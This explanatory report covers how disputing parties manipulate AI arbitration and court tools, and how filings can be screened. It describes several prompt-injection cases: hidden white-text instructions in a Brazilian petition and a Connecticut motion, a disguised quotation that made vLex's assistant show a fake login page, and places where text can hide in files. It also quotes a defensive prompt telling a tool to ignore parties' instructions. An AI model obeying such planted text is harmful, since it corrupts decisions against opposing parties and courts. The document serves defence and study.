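# How parties to a dispute can manipulate AI decision systems, and how to detect and limit it

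## What an automated adjudicator reads, and where the parties can influence it

An automated adjudicator is an AI system that decides a dispute, or that summarises, recommends or drafts for the person who decides it. Courts, arbitral institutions and online marketplaces use such systems, mainly to save time and money on cases that rely mostly on documents. The parties to the dispute write or choose almost all of the system's input, and each gains if the system errs in their favour. A party manipulates the system when they influence its decision, or the decision it assists, by means other than true facts and open argument.

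People tried to mislead human judges long before AI systems existed, but these systems can be misled in some new ways. For example, text that is invisible on the page may still reach the model. Because one system handles many cases, a trick that works once can work again for anyone who learns of it. Defending such a system starts with knowing what goes into it, when, and from whom.

### The arrangements in use

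The best-documented example of an automated adjudicator comes from arbitration, a private process in which the parties agree to let a neutral outsider decide their dispute and courts enforce the decision, called an award. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading US arbitration provider, launched its AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided from documents, without a hearing. *All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026) reports that it runs on OpenAI's models. Mondaq's *International Arbitration* reports that the developers trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

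The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the steps in an AI-led arbitration. Both sides must opt in. The claimant pays $2,500 and files a statement with exhibits and legal authorities, the respondent has ten business days to answer, and the claimant may reply. The system summarises each side's filings, and the parties correct the summaries. It then produces a case summary, a timeline and a list of key issues, on which the parties may comment. A human arbitrator, whom the system selects from the AAA's roster, reviews the summaries and comments, edits the issues, and gives feedback on an AI-written analysis of each one. The system then drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and signs the result. The parties never see the issue analyses or the draft, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator*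 page.

It is hard to establish how much the tool has decided so far. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) noted in May that the tool had issued no award as of March, partly because both sides have to consent. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) traces such figures to early testing, and until at least March they were not based on any finished dispute. In July the AAA's *Release Notes* limited the platform to money claims and excluded binding arbitration in California. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) reports that a statute taking effect there in January 2027 will forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of a decision to generative AI. In September Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026)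 still described a tool for documents-only construction cases, although Quinn Emanuel had expected other kinds of case to follow later in the year.

Court assistants prepare material and leave the decision to the judge. Feiner describes a review by Daniel Ho of Stanford University and Helena Lyng-Olsen, who found court staff using AI to classify filings, and judges or their staff using it to build timelines and search exhibits. Some also used it to predict outcomes and supply legal analysis. The Brazilian court tool Galileu is another such assistant. Arbitrators have similar tools. Pinsent Masons reports that the AAA gives its panel members Clearbrief, which summarises evidence, generates timelines and links citations inside draft awards. A judge who works from an AI timeline starts from the events it contains. Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, suggested in 2024 that judges consult chatbots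 about the ordinary meaning of words. He listed among the drawbacks that litigants might try to game the chatbots, but he did not think this ruled out the idea.

Online marketplaces and payment companies settle disputes between customers under their own terms. A buyer reports that a parcel never arrived, the seller uploads a delivery record, and the system compares the two, perhaps along with both accounts' histories, and grants or refuses a refund. Staff might see the case only if someone appeals. The cases are numerous and the sums small, so paying someone to read each one can cost more than the amount in dispute. Companies have good reason to keep the details of these systems private, and outsiders know far less about them than about the AAA's system.

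Gabriel and Latzel's *AI-Assisted Arbitrators* sorts such arrangements by how much of the decision the AI controls. In assisted drafting, a person decides and the AI handles ancillary text. A "supervised AI arbitrator" writes the whole award, which a person scrutinises and adopts. The AAA's tool fits this description. An "autonomous" one issues the award alone, and a marketplace that refunds without staff review comes close to this. A court assistant starts out as assisted drafting, but a judge who asks it for the legal analysis and adopts the answer has given it more control over the decision, without anyone announcing the change.

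### Why a language model confuses material with instructions

A language model is a program that continues text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The model produces summaries, analyses and draft awards this way. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings, which developers adjust first using a very large body of text and then using examples of requests with good responses. Because of that later training, the model continues "Summarise the following statement" with a summary.

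An institution using such a model writes its instructions in ordinary language, for example to summarise the claimant's case neutrally and list the exhibits. The software adds the text of the filing after the instructions and sends both to the model as one sequence. Markers show where the instructions stop and the filing begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only a learned tendency to treat the two parts differently. Every earlier token can affect the probabilities of later ones. A well-built database receives commands and values separately, so it still treats a customer's surname as a surname if it looks like a command, but language models have no such separate channel.

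Legal text makes this problem worse because honest filings contain many sentences phrased as orders, such as "The tribunal should dismiss the counterclaim" or "The contractor shall complete the works by 1 May." The model has to report these sentences rather than obey them, but a hidden instruction (text placed in a filing to command the model, usually invisible to human readers) can be phrased the same way. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over the contents of a document. This training makes a hidden instruction less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out, and a party with many cases can try many times.

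### One filing, from upload to signature

Suppose a roofing contractor claims $60,000 in unpaid invoices, and the building's owner answers that the roof leaks. The contractor files a four-page statement, the contract, thirty emails, some photographs and two legal authorities.

The contractor controls nearly everything about what it uploads. It chooses which thirty emails to include out of perhaps three hundred, how to name and order the files, and whether the photographs show this roof or another one. Under the AAA's rules, both the AI and the human arbitrator consider only the position, argument and evidence in the parties' submissions. This protects each side from material it had no chance to answer, but it also makes the parties the only source of facts. If the owner opts in and then misses the deadline, the case proceeds on the contractor's submissions alone.

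Next, software extracts the text. A PDF can carry a text layer that differs from the page a person sees, and software that recognises characters in scanned images can pick up print too faint or small for a human reader to notice. The contractor made the files, so it controls whether the model receives the same text that the arbitrator sees.

The summary comes next, and the contractor can influence it through emphasis. If the contractor's statement opens with the unpaid invoices and doesn't mention the leak until page four, the summary may emphasize the invoices over the leak too. The AAA's main safeguard at this stage is to show the parties the summaries and take their comments. An owner who reads the summary carefully should notice if it omits the leak, but the comments are also text from interested parties. An omission is weak evidence of anyone's intentions, because software faults can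 also cause errors. The July release notes list a known fault in which the case page may wrongly indicate that the claimant filed no position statement.

Past awards used in training shape the model's settings in advance. Many legal tools also use retrieval, in which a search program finds passages in a database and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The program looks for decisions that resemble the query, so the contractor's wording influences what it finds. The two authorities the contractor cites enter the input directly, even if they don't exist or the statement misdescribes them. Ho told Feiner that it is "unclear and undocumented" how such tools deal with precedent that keeps changing. A party with many disputes also influences the pool of past decisions over the years, because it helps determine which of its disputes end in a decision that a database can hold. Outsiders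 cannot check the AAA's 1,500 awards for that kind of skew because awards are generally confidential, as Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* points out.

The parties add nothing new while the system drafts, but they can test their submissions beforehand. The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, which takes one party's submission and returns a non-binding simulated decision. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) says that the simulator uses the same AI reasoning as the AI Arbitrator and advises parties to test their submissions in it. A contractor who learns that the claim is weak and settles has used the simulator as the AAA intends. But a contractor could also submit six versions of the same facts and keep the wording that wins. If the simulator and the AI Arbitrator respond alike, the contractor would then start the real case with a statement already fitted to the model. No public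 evidence shows that anyone has done this.

The human arbitrator comes last. Either party can object to the arbitrator on grounds such as bias, and the rules say that the AAA "will remove" the arbitrator and the system will then appoint another. The rules set no test for an objection and no limit on how many a party may make, although the AAA interprets its own rules and could presumably stop an obvious abuse. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. According to Mondaq, the AAA has not said how closely the arbitrator must read the underlying file in that time. Feiner notes that the arbitrator receives summaries, whereas an arbitrator in an ordinary case might begin with hundreds of pages. The saving comes from using summaries, but an error in one may not be seen by anyone who has read the original. After signing the award, the arbitrator may correct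 only clerical and arithmetical errors.

A careful human judge working from documents can also miss a fraud. *Fabrication and Delegation* (Bell, 2025), by Andrew Bell, Chief Justice of New South Wales, recounts a 2023 case in which somebody asked the High Court in London to enforce an arbitration award of about £70 million that did not exist. Large parts of the supposed award were copied from an unrelated judgment. The judge considered the application "with some care", put its oddities down to foreign drafting, and let it through the first stage. He later explained that he was not looking for fraud. Only an urgent application to set the order aside stopped enforcement. The judge had heard from only one side, which made the forgery easier to miss, and Bell says it is unclear whether AI produced it. The case is still evidence against relying on a human signature to confirm authenticity, unless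 the person who signs has the time and a reason to look for fraud.

### Where advocacy ends

The right to be heard entitles each party to put its case, however one-sided, and to answer the other side's. This covers Dechert's advice to write for "AI readability", with clear headings, exhibits in a logical sequence and concise statements, all of which a human arbitrator would also welcome. A party goes beyond advocacy when it relies on something false, such as a forged delivery note, or on something that the opponent and the human reviewer cannot see and answer, such as an invisible sentence instructing the model to favour the claimant. The invisible sentence is improper even if every fact in the filing is correct. The AAA's rules require parties to behave honestly and allow it to stop administering the case, or a party's related caseload, if they breach its separate standards of conduct. The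 rules themselves contain nothing about text aimed at the model.

Several common practices fall between the two. Selective emphasis is ordinary advocacy as long as the opponent can supply what is missing. It becomes misleading when the omission makes a true statement give a false impression, as when the contractor quotes the email that accepts the roof but leaves out the one, sent an hour later, that withdraws the acceptance. A filing is harder to classify when every sentence is true and visible but the party chose the wording because tests showed that it influences the model. A human opponent can answer the argument but not the effect of the phrasing. No tribunal could ban good phrasing, so the main remedy has to be making the system less sensitive to it.

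Volume abuse means filing many claims, or one claim many times, to gain from the number of claims rather than their merits. But if a company overcharges 500 customers by $30 each, they all have real grievances, and their claims will look alike because the same thing happened to each of them. A shared template is therefore very weak evidence of abuse, and a reviewer needs to check whether each claim would stand if it were the only one.

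A company that settles every dispute it would lose and fights every one it would win leaves a record of decisions that makes its position look stronger than it is, and an automated adjudicator may learn from that record or retrieve decisions from it. Settling a weak case is lawful, and courts encourage it. An arranged case is one that a party stages, settles or leaves uncontested so that its outcome will influence later cases. Whether a case was arranged therefore depends on the party's purpose, which a single file seldom shows. Sometimes the purpose is clear, as in a sham arbitration Bell describes, whose only function was to produce an award declaring certain disputed videos genuine. A Geneva court convicted those responsible of forgery in 2021, and an appeal chamber upheld the convictions.

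| Kind of manipulation | What the party does | Stage it attacks | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Places text in a filing to command the model | Text extraction, with effects on the summary and the draft | One case, if someone compares the extracted text with the visible page |
| Fabricated evidence | Makes or alters a document, image, recording or statement | Upload, with effects at every later stage | Often one case, if someone checks it against an outside source; many cases when the same forgery recurs |
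| Framing | Presents the same facts and law so as to shift the result | Summary and draft | One case can hint at it, if the system decides a reworded version differently; many cases show its size |
| Volume abuse | Files in numbers to gain from the number | Upload, and the time available for human sign-off | Only many cases |
| Arranged cases | Stages, settles or leaves cases uncontested to shape later ones | Retrieval of past decisions, and training | Usually only many cases |

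### Why most alarms are false when manipulation is rare

Any check for manipulation misses some manipulated filings and flags some honest ones. Its detection rate is the share of manipulated filings that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest filings that it flags. A reviewer looking at a flagged filing needs to know how likely it is that the party did something wrong, and neither rate gives that probability.

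Take an institution that receives 10,000 filings a year, of which 50 contain manipulation, and a check with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% (the figures are invented, to show the arithmetic). The check flags 45 of the 50. It also flags 2% of the 9,950 honest filings, which makes 199. Of 244 alarms, 45 are real, or about 18%, and more than four in five point at an honest party. In general, if p is the share of filings that contain manipulation, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

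share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

With p at 5% instead of 0.5%, 450 of the same check's 640 alarms would be real, about 70%, only because there would be more to find. Accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. At 0.5%, the check classifies about 98% of filings correctly, but a program that never flags anything would score 99.5%.

A second check on the flagged filings helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same two rates, it would keep about 40 of the 45 real alarms and only 4 of the 199 false ones, so roughly nine in ten of the remaining alarms would be real. However, about 10 manipulated filings would go undetected instead of 5. The two checks' errors are rarely fully independent, though. Both may wrongly flag a badly scanned contract with odd formatting, or a filing by someone who writes in a second language.

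Nobody knows p for most kinds of manipulation, since the cases that come to light are the ones that failed. An institution can still measure its false-alarm rate. For instance, it can run a hidden-instruction check on filings that predate its use of AI. Those filings should contain no instructions aimed at a model, so nearly every alarm is false. Detection rates are harder to trust because they usually come from test cases that the defenders planted, which resemble the attacks they already know.

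## Screening filings for hidden instructions to the model

In 2026 two courts punished people for hiding instructions to an AI model in filings. Neither court found that the hidden text had changed a decision, but the rulings show how litigants hide such instructions and what a screening system would have to catch.

### The Parauapebas petition

In the first case, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined a worker's two lawyers on 12 May 2026 because their petition contained a sentence in white type on a white background. According to Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, the sentence instructed any AI to contest the petition only superficially and to leave its documents unchallenged, regardless of any other command. The worker had asked the court to recognise an employment relationship and award severance, overtime and hazard pay. The employer never answered,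 and the court upheld part of the claim. The fine was about R$84,250, which was 10% of the R$842,500.87 at which the worker had valued the claim.

The text's wording fits the opponent's software better than the court's, because it refers to contesting the petition and challenging its documents, which is the defendant's job, not the judge's. Several accounts nevertheless assume that the lawyers were targeting the court. Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking*, for example, describes the text as designed to manipulate Galileu, the labour courts' AI assistant. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso bar, thinks the text could have worked on either side's tools. The court fined the lawyers 10%, half the maximum, partly because the employer had filed no defence that the instruction could have weakened.

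Accounts also differ on how the text was found. Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, write that Galileu flagged and blocked the passage before the model processed it. Sagin writes that the court noticed something odd about the document and revealed the sentence by changing the font colour. Sagin quotes the judgment at length, and adds that Brazilian courts' public documentation generally shows no filter for hidden text. The judgment does mention Galileu, so both accounts may be partly right, but the case is weak evidence that automatic screening works.

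Brazilian procedure normally leaves it to the bar to discipline lawyers. The court fined these two directly because only a lawyer may draft a petition, and the client had neither the technical knowledge nor any access to the drafting. That reasoning applies much less to an exhibit somebody else wrote than to a document the lawyer wrote.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott was suing a health company in Connecticut without a lawyer. A clerk had refused his request for a default, a ruling against a party that fails to respond in time. On 24 July 2026 he filed a new motion for default. He included instructions in tiny white type under the heading and again at the end, telling any AI model reading the document to agree with it and work towards reversing the clerk's refusal. Another filing that day contained part of the same text.

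Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the file on paper. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits the discovery to someone working for the court. On 31 July the court ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. He then hid some nonsense, a greeting and a link to a cartoon video in three further filings, two of which he submitted on the morning of the hearing.

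The Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings, and Spader denied the motion after reading a printed copy, Mondaq reports. He sanctioned Elliott anyway, on 6 August. "The wrong lies in the attempt," he wrote (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*). The court and the opponent both rely on the visible page being everything the filer wrote. Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a private message to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer. His earlier order had noted that opposing parties and their lawyers may use AI tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*. The Parauapebas court likewise held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the text. A rule that punished only successful attempts would be very hard to enforce, because one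 can rarely prove why a model produced a particular sentence.

Connecticut had adopted rules in June that require filers to verify what an AI tool produces, but no Connecticut rule mentioned hidden instructions. Spader observed that a verification rule does not cover someone who tampers with the input, so he relied on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings.

Elliott defended the hidden instruction as an audit of the court. He suspected that nobody was reading his motions, since some had come back with only the word "DENIED". He told 404 Media that the text would confirm the court's use of AI if there was any, and that otherwise nobody would ever discover it. Within a week, a person found it without using AI. Elliott's explanation also omits that the text asked for agreement with his motion, so a positive result would have been a ruling against his opponent. He could have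 tested for AI by asking for a harmless sign instead. Spader did not believe the explanation, and pointed out that Elliott could have raised the court's use of AI in visible text.

The sanction was narrow and lets Elliott continue his case, but he must file on paper at the clerk's office. He objected that pale grey text on paper could remain readable after the clerk scans it. This is a reasonable objection, although printing does remove everything else that can be hidden in a file.

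### What a single test on ChatGPT can establish

404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT generated a denial. When the reporters then asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT answered that it had noticed the text and ignored it.

This is only mildly reassuring. Spader had also denied the motion, so the hidden text would have had to rescue a losing argument, and a close case might have gone differently. The article doesn't describe a second run without the hidden text, which is the only way to see what effect the text had. The model claimed to have ignored the text when it was asked a leading question, and a model's account of its own earlier output is poor evidence of how it produced that output. The article also doesn't mention any warning in the model's first answer, so a clerk who asked only for a decision might not have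 learned about the text. According to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), lawyers who ran their own tests found that some models quickly pointed out hidden instructions and others did not.

A better test uses pairs of filings that are identical except for the hidden text, includes close cases, and repeats each pair many times. If an instruction succeeds with probability s, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for s gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after n failures in a row. That rate is 95% after one failure, which rules out almost nothing, but it falls to about 10% after 30 failures and about 1% after 300.

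Even a 1% success rate is a concern when one party files many claims. If the attempts are independent, someone who puts the same instruction into 100 filings has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Files therefore still need to be inspected before the model reads them, even if the model does well on a test set.

### Screening a filing, step by step

The first step is to store the file exactly as it arrived, because cleaning it destroys evidence. The stored record should include the time of arrival, the account that uploaded the file and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Sagin likewise advises lawyers who suspect an opponent's document to keep the original unconverted and ask the court for an expert examination. Reporters at 404 Media could check the Connecticut story themselves because the court's website still held the original filings.

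Next, software compares what a person sees with what the model would receive. A PDF's text layer holds characters along with their colour, size and position, and extraction programs usually keep only the characters. Character recognition works from a picture of the page, so it misses white letters on a white background. (It does pick up very pale text, so Harris Beach Murtha's statement that it picks up hidden text is only partly right.) The screener extracts the text both ways, lines up the two versions and looks for runs of words that appear in only one. Sagin describes a version that anyone can do by hand, which is to select everything in the document, copy it and paste it into a plain text editor.

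The comparison also catches tampering that contains no instructions. The roofing contractor's invoice could show $6,000 on the page but $60,000 in the text layer, and a summary built from the text layer would report $60,000.

Many mismatches between a filing's extracted text and its visible page are innocent. Office scanners routinely add an invisible text layer to make scanned documents searchable. Authors add image descriptions for blind readers, and a clumsy redaction leaves the original words under a black box. Flagging all invisible text would catch a large share of honest filings, so screening has to take into account what the extra words are. Short fragments usually come from text-recognition errors. A person should review any full sentence that appears nowhere on the page, but a check that flags only long passages will miss short commands.

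Instructions can also be hidden in parts of a file that don't show on the page, where they leave no suspicious white gap for a judge to notice. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a technical note from the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais state courts in Brazil, lists file properties, comments and zero-width characters. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* adds the document's styles.

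The third step is to give the model a clean copy. The safest method is to turn each page into an image and extract the text with character recognition, which discards nearly everything a person could not see. Converting the file directly to plain text can preserve hidden instructions. If the software copies characters from the text layer, a white sentence looks like any other in the output, and nobody reading it can tell that the sentence was hidden. The Rondônia state court in Brazil recommended conversion to plain text in a 2025 note that Sagin summarises, so it matters which kind of conversion an institution buys. Character recognition misreads figures, tables and handwriting, so somebody should check the page when the recognised text and the text layer disagree on an amount or a date.

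The system has to treat everything a party submits as material to analyse, not as commands. An institution can add a sentence saying this to its instructions to the model, which Sagin calls simple but effective. The sentence lowers the risk that the model will follow a hidden instruction but cannot remove it, because the model receives the sentence and the filing in the same stream of text.

Limiting the model's task gives firmer protection. CIJMG recommends that court staff use AI only for tasks such as summarising and extracting information, and never to weigh evidence or decide the merits. A model that can only fill in a form with dates and amounts may still get a date wrong, but the form has no field for recommending that the court grant the motion.

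The harm hidden instructions can do also depends on how the surrounding software handles the model's output. Lee and Wood describe a test that researchers at the security firm PromptArmor ran in December 2025 on Vincent, the AI assistant in the legal research platform vLex. Hidden text in a document, disguised as a witness quotation, led the assistant to display a fake login page that would have sent the user's password to an attacker. This worked because the software turned the model's output into a working web page. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. A court tool that shows summaries as plain text, with no live links and no access to other systems, prevents that kind of harm.

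Last, a second model checks the first one's output, as CIJMG also suggests. It should receive the clean copy of the filing but not the raw file, because the same hidden text may mislead it too. With the clean copy, it can test whether each statement in the summary has a source in the filing and whether each side's main arguments appear. Lee and Wood doubt the value of checking outputs, because a reviewer cannot tell from the answer whose instructions the model followed. That is true if the reviewer sees only the answer.

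For a more direct check, the institution can run the first model on both the raw text and the clean copy and compare the two summaries, though this costs twice as much. If an argument is missing from the summary of the raw text but appears in the summary of the clean copy, a person should find out why. A single difference proves little, however, because a model's output varies from run to run.

CIJMG also relies on court staff to read and validate everything the AI writes, and says that this neutralises any instruction that gets past the filters. But in its note's own example, a hidden command tells the AI to leave the other side's arguments out of the summary. The resulting summary would read fluently and show no sign of the omission, so staff would have to open the filings to discover it.

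### A defensive prompt that drafts the sanction

CIJMG published its note on 5 May 2026, a week before the Parauapebas ruling. The note includes a sample prompt that judges and their staff can paste into an AI tool. The opening, which is sound, tells the tool to ignore any instruction from the parties about how to draft the decision and to accept commands only from the operator.

When the tool finds an injection, the rest of the prompt requires it to print a notice above the draft. The notice must give the full name and taxpayer number of the party who inserted the text, the lawyer's name and bar number, the hidden text and its location, and whether the tool followed the hidden instructions. The tool must then add a separate chapter to the decision that condemns the party, sets the fine at the legal maximum, and orders letters to the bar and the criminal prosecutor.

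Suppose the roofing contractor files thirty emails as exhibits, and one has a supplier's standard brochure attached. The supplier long ago put a hidden line in the brochure to influence purchasing software, and the contractor has never seen that line. The model is prompted to say who inserted the text, but the file shows only who uploaded it, and the template has no entry for "unknown". The model will probably write a draft that names the contractor and its lawyer as the culprits and requests that a prosecutor investigate them.

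Now suppose the building's owner planted the line. During the dispute, he emails the contractor a document that he expects her to file, with an instruction in white type that favours her side. The trick works if the tool finds the instruction, even if the model doesn't follow it, because the defensive prompt makes the model add a particular passage to the draft judgment. The prompt therefore gives parties a way to influence the draft, which it was supposed to prevent, and better detection makes the trick more reliable. Neither the Brazilian nor the Connecticut case involved anything like this, and no public report describes it. However, the method takes almost no effort, and the victim may struggle to prove where the text came from.

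The prompt also conflicts with the note that contains it. CIJMG says that staff should never ask AI to judge the merits or weigh evidence, but deciding who hid a sentence, and why, requires weighing evidence. The note also requires the judge to warn the party before imposing this kind of fine, and suggests an order asking whether the petition contains a hidden prompt. The template skips that stage and drafts the maximum fine. A judge could delete the chapter, but it is awkward to start from a finished condemnation before asking what happened.

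False alarms make this worse. The prompt covers instructions that are "ocultos ou expressos" (hidden or openly stated), and every petition openly asks the court to decide something, so the tool could flag ordinary requests. Because real manipulation is rare, most of the alarms could be about honest parties, and each would come with a condemnation already drafted.

A safer prompt would keep the opening, then ask the tool to report only the text's exact words, its location, and the account that uploaded the file. A person would then compare the stored original with the visible page, find out where the document came from, and hear from the party before deciding anything. The prompt should not ask the tool whether it followed the text, because its answer would be no more reliable than ChatGPT's answer to the reporters. A missing notice does not prove that a filing is clean, since a hidden instruction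 that works could also suppress the notice.

### How common the practice is

Two court cases are too few to show much about how often parties hide instructions in filings. In at least one of them, and probably both, a person found the text because the page looked odd, so the known cases are skewed towards the crudest method. Instructions hidden in the file's properties would have left no gap on the page.

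People in other fields have tried the same thing. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026) cites reports of academics who hid prompts in papers to win favourable reviews, and of jobseekers who put white text in their résumés. The reports go back to 2023, so the idea was known well before the two rulings. They do not show how often this happens in court. A jobseeker sends out dozens of résumés and risks little more than rejection, while a litigant faces an opponent with a motive to inspect the file and a judge who can impose a fine. Marketplace claimants are more like jobseekers, because they can file often, the sums are small, and perhaps no person reads what they upload.

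An institution can estimate its own rate. Let f be the share of filings that the check flags in an archive from before the institution used AI, when nearly every alarm was false, and let a be the share it flags now. If p is the share of current filings with hidden instructions and d the detection rate, then a = pd + (1 − p)f, and so

p = (a − f) / (d − f).

Suppose the check flags 300 of 100,000 old filings and 360 of 100,000 new ones, with a detection rate of 90%. Then p is about 0.07%, or 67 filings in 100,000. Because counts of this size vary by chance, the data are consistent with anything from about 10 to about 120 filings in 100,000. The estimate also covers only the hiding methods the check can detect, and it will be wrong if honest filings have changed since the old ones were made, for example because more people now file searchable scans.

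Brazil has enough court documents for such a study. Its national repository, Codex, held about 3.6 billion in 2023, according to Sagin, who expects any future audit to find hidden text there easily. However, Codex stores documents as plain text, which does not preserve text colour. Auditors could search it for sentences addressed to an AI, but they would need the original files to show that someone had hidden those sentences.

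### What screening leaves in place

Comparing the page with the extracted text should catch most white-on-white sentences like the two in these cases. This check can miss very pale print, which may appear in both versions. Each new file format also adds places to hide text that the screener may not know about.

An institution's screening protects the opposing party's software only if the institution shares the result. It can send both sides the clean copy and a note of anything it removed. In the Connecticut case, the court had no AI to mislead, and the defendant's lawyers were the readers most likely to have used a tool that processed the hidden text.

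Comparing the page with the text layer won't catch an instruction in plain sight, because the two match. A party can place one in an image caption, in a bibliography or near the end of a very long exhibit, all of which are on CIJMG's list. Software can search for sentences that address an AI system, but it will also flag documents that discuss the problem honestly. The Parauapebas judgment, for example, quotes the hidden sentence in full. Spader used Google's Gemini to translate that judgment, so an instruction addressed to AI entered an AI tool for a legitimate reason. A party can also avoid the search by addressing the instruction to the tribunal, which makes it look like an ordinary request for relief.

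A visible instruction may not be misconduct. Spader wrote that Elliott was free to address the use of AI in words that everyone could see and answer. On that view, a court may have no ground to punish a party for a visible line telling AI tools to give its evidence full weight, so protection depends on the model disregarding the line. If a human reviewer reads the whole filing, the line will probably embarrass the party who wrote it. But on a marketplace that grants refunds without staff review, a claimant has no reason to hide the text.

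## Checking whether evidence is fabricated

A filing can pass every test for hidden text and still contain a photograph of damage that never happened. At a hearing, a judge can question a witness or ask to see the damaged object. An adjudicator that works only from documents can do neither, so it depends on each exhibit being what the party says it is. This mattered less when a convincing forgery took skill. Now anyone with a phone can fake a photograph, a receipt, a chat history or a voice recording in minutes for almost nothing. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, told the committee that drafts the US federal rules of evidence that people cannot distinguish media made by recent models from authentic material.

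### The Mendones videos

Ariel and Maridol Mendones sued the property company Cushman & Wakefield in Alameda County, California, without a lawyer. In March 2025 they asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and supported the request with videos, photographs and screenshots of messages. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that nine of the exhibits were deepfakes, created or altered with generative AI.

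The judge noticed the problem by looking and listening. In two of the videos, a witness appeared to testify, but her face hardly moved and the picture looped. EDRM recounts that a third exhibit seemed to show the same woman in a real conversation, so the judge had something to compare them with. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes the judge's description of a monotone speaker who chose odd words and didn't pause where a person would. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) adds that the lips did not match the words, that another video put a speaker in colour against a black-and-white background, and that the typeface and spacing in some iPhone messages looked wrong.

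At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable. The judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain. She also examined one video's metadata (information that a device stores in a file about how and when it was made). The metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Apple's AI features need iOS 18 and a far newer phone, so they could not have made the video look the way it did. The judge dismissed the case permanently on 9 September.

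Three months had passed between the motion and the hearing. Kolakowski also had "lingering suspicions" about many other exhibits, but her court lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them all, so it never established how much of the remaining evidence was genuine.

An automated adjudicator could easily have missed most of the signs the judge listed if it handled video by transcribing the soundtrack. The transcript would have included the odd choice of words, but not the looping picture, the mismatched lips or the black-and-white background. A system that accepts video needs to examine the video itself, and a reviewer who receives only a summary of testimony should at least be told that a recording exists.

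### The Airbnb photographs

The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025) describes a second case, in which a host falsely accused a London academic of causing thousands of pounds' worth of damage to an apartment. The host sent photographs to Airbnb, which handled the claim itself and told the academic to pay $7,082.

The guest herself noticed that the cracks in a coffee table did not quite match between two of the host's pictures, which she said could not happen in genuine photographs of one object. She appealed, and PetaPixel's *Airbnb Host Allegedly Edited Images to Make False Damages Claim Against Guest* (2025) reports that she offered an eyewitness who had been with her at checkout and would testify under oath. Airbnb did not change its decision until The Guardian asked about the case. VICE's *Airbnb Host Accused of Using AI to Fake $16K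 in Damage* reports that Airbnb reversed the decision five days later. It refunded her $670, then $1,140, and finally offered the full $5,700 she had paid for the stay. It also apologised and began an internal review.

The Which? article *How your holiday rental could charge you £500 for damages* states as fact that the host used AI. The Guardian is more careful and attributes the claim of manipulation to the guest. A different angle or lens can change how a crack looks, so a mismatch between photos is a good reason to demand the original files, but it does not show who made the pictures or how.

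Airbnb had reason to be suspicious, because both pictures came from the host and anyone who compared them could have seen the difference. A process that checks only whether each photograph shows damage would accept both. The company also had an offer of testimony from someone who had been in the room, but it seems to have been unable or unwilling to use it.

### An indictment based on fabricated recordings

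The US rule-makers learned of a third case in 2026 because one judge mentioned it in a survey. According to Brinsa, a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and prosecutors in Texas used it to obtain a federal indictment. The government later dropped the case without giving a reason on the docket. The fabrication was revealed in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

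Nobody has established that AI produced this material, so it may not belong with the other two cases. It does show that a fabrication can get far in a process that involves many professionals, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught it. As with hidden instructions, the known cases are probably the crudest. Kolakowski caught videos with stiff faces and a visible loop, but a better-made video might have entered the record unchallenged.

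### Obtaining the original file and its history

A sensible procedure starts with quick checks on the file. The institution asks for the original, looks at its provenance records and metadata, and runs a detector on it. It then seeks independent corroboration, asks the other side about the evidence, and sends anything still in doubt to a human reviewer.

The institution should ask for the original file from the device that made it, because copying removes information. A camera saves a picture with the time, the device and its settings. Messaging apps usually compress the picture again and discard most of those details, and a screenshot is a new file with a new date. The institution can also ask for the pictures taken just before and after. Someone who photographs a broken table usually takes several pictures, and a forger would have to make them all consistent. For messages, the institution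 should ask for an export of the whole conversation.

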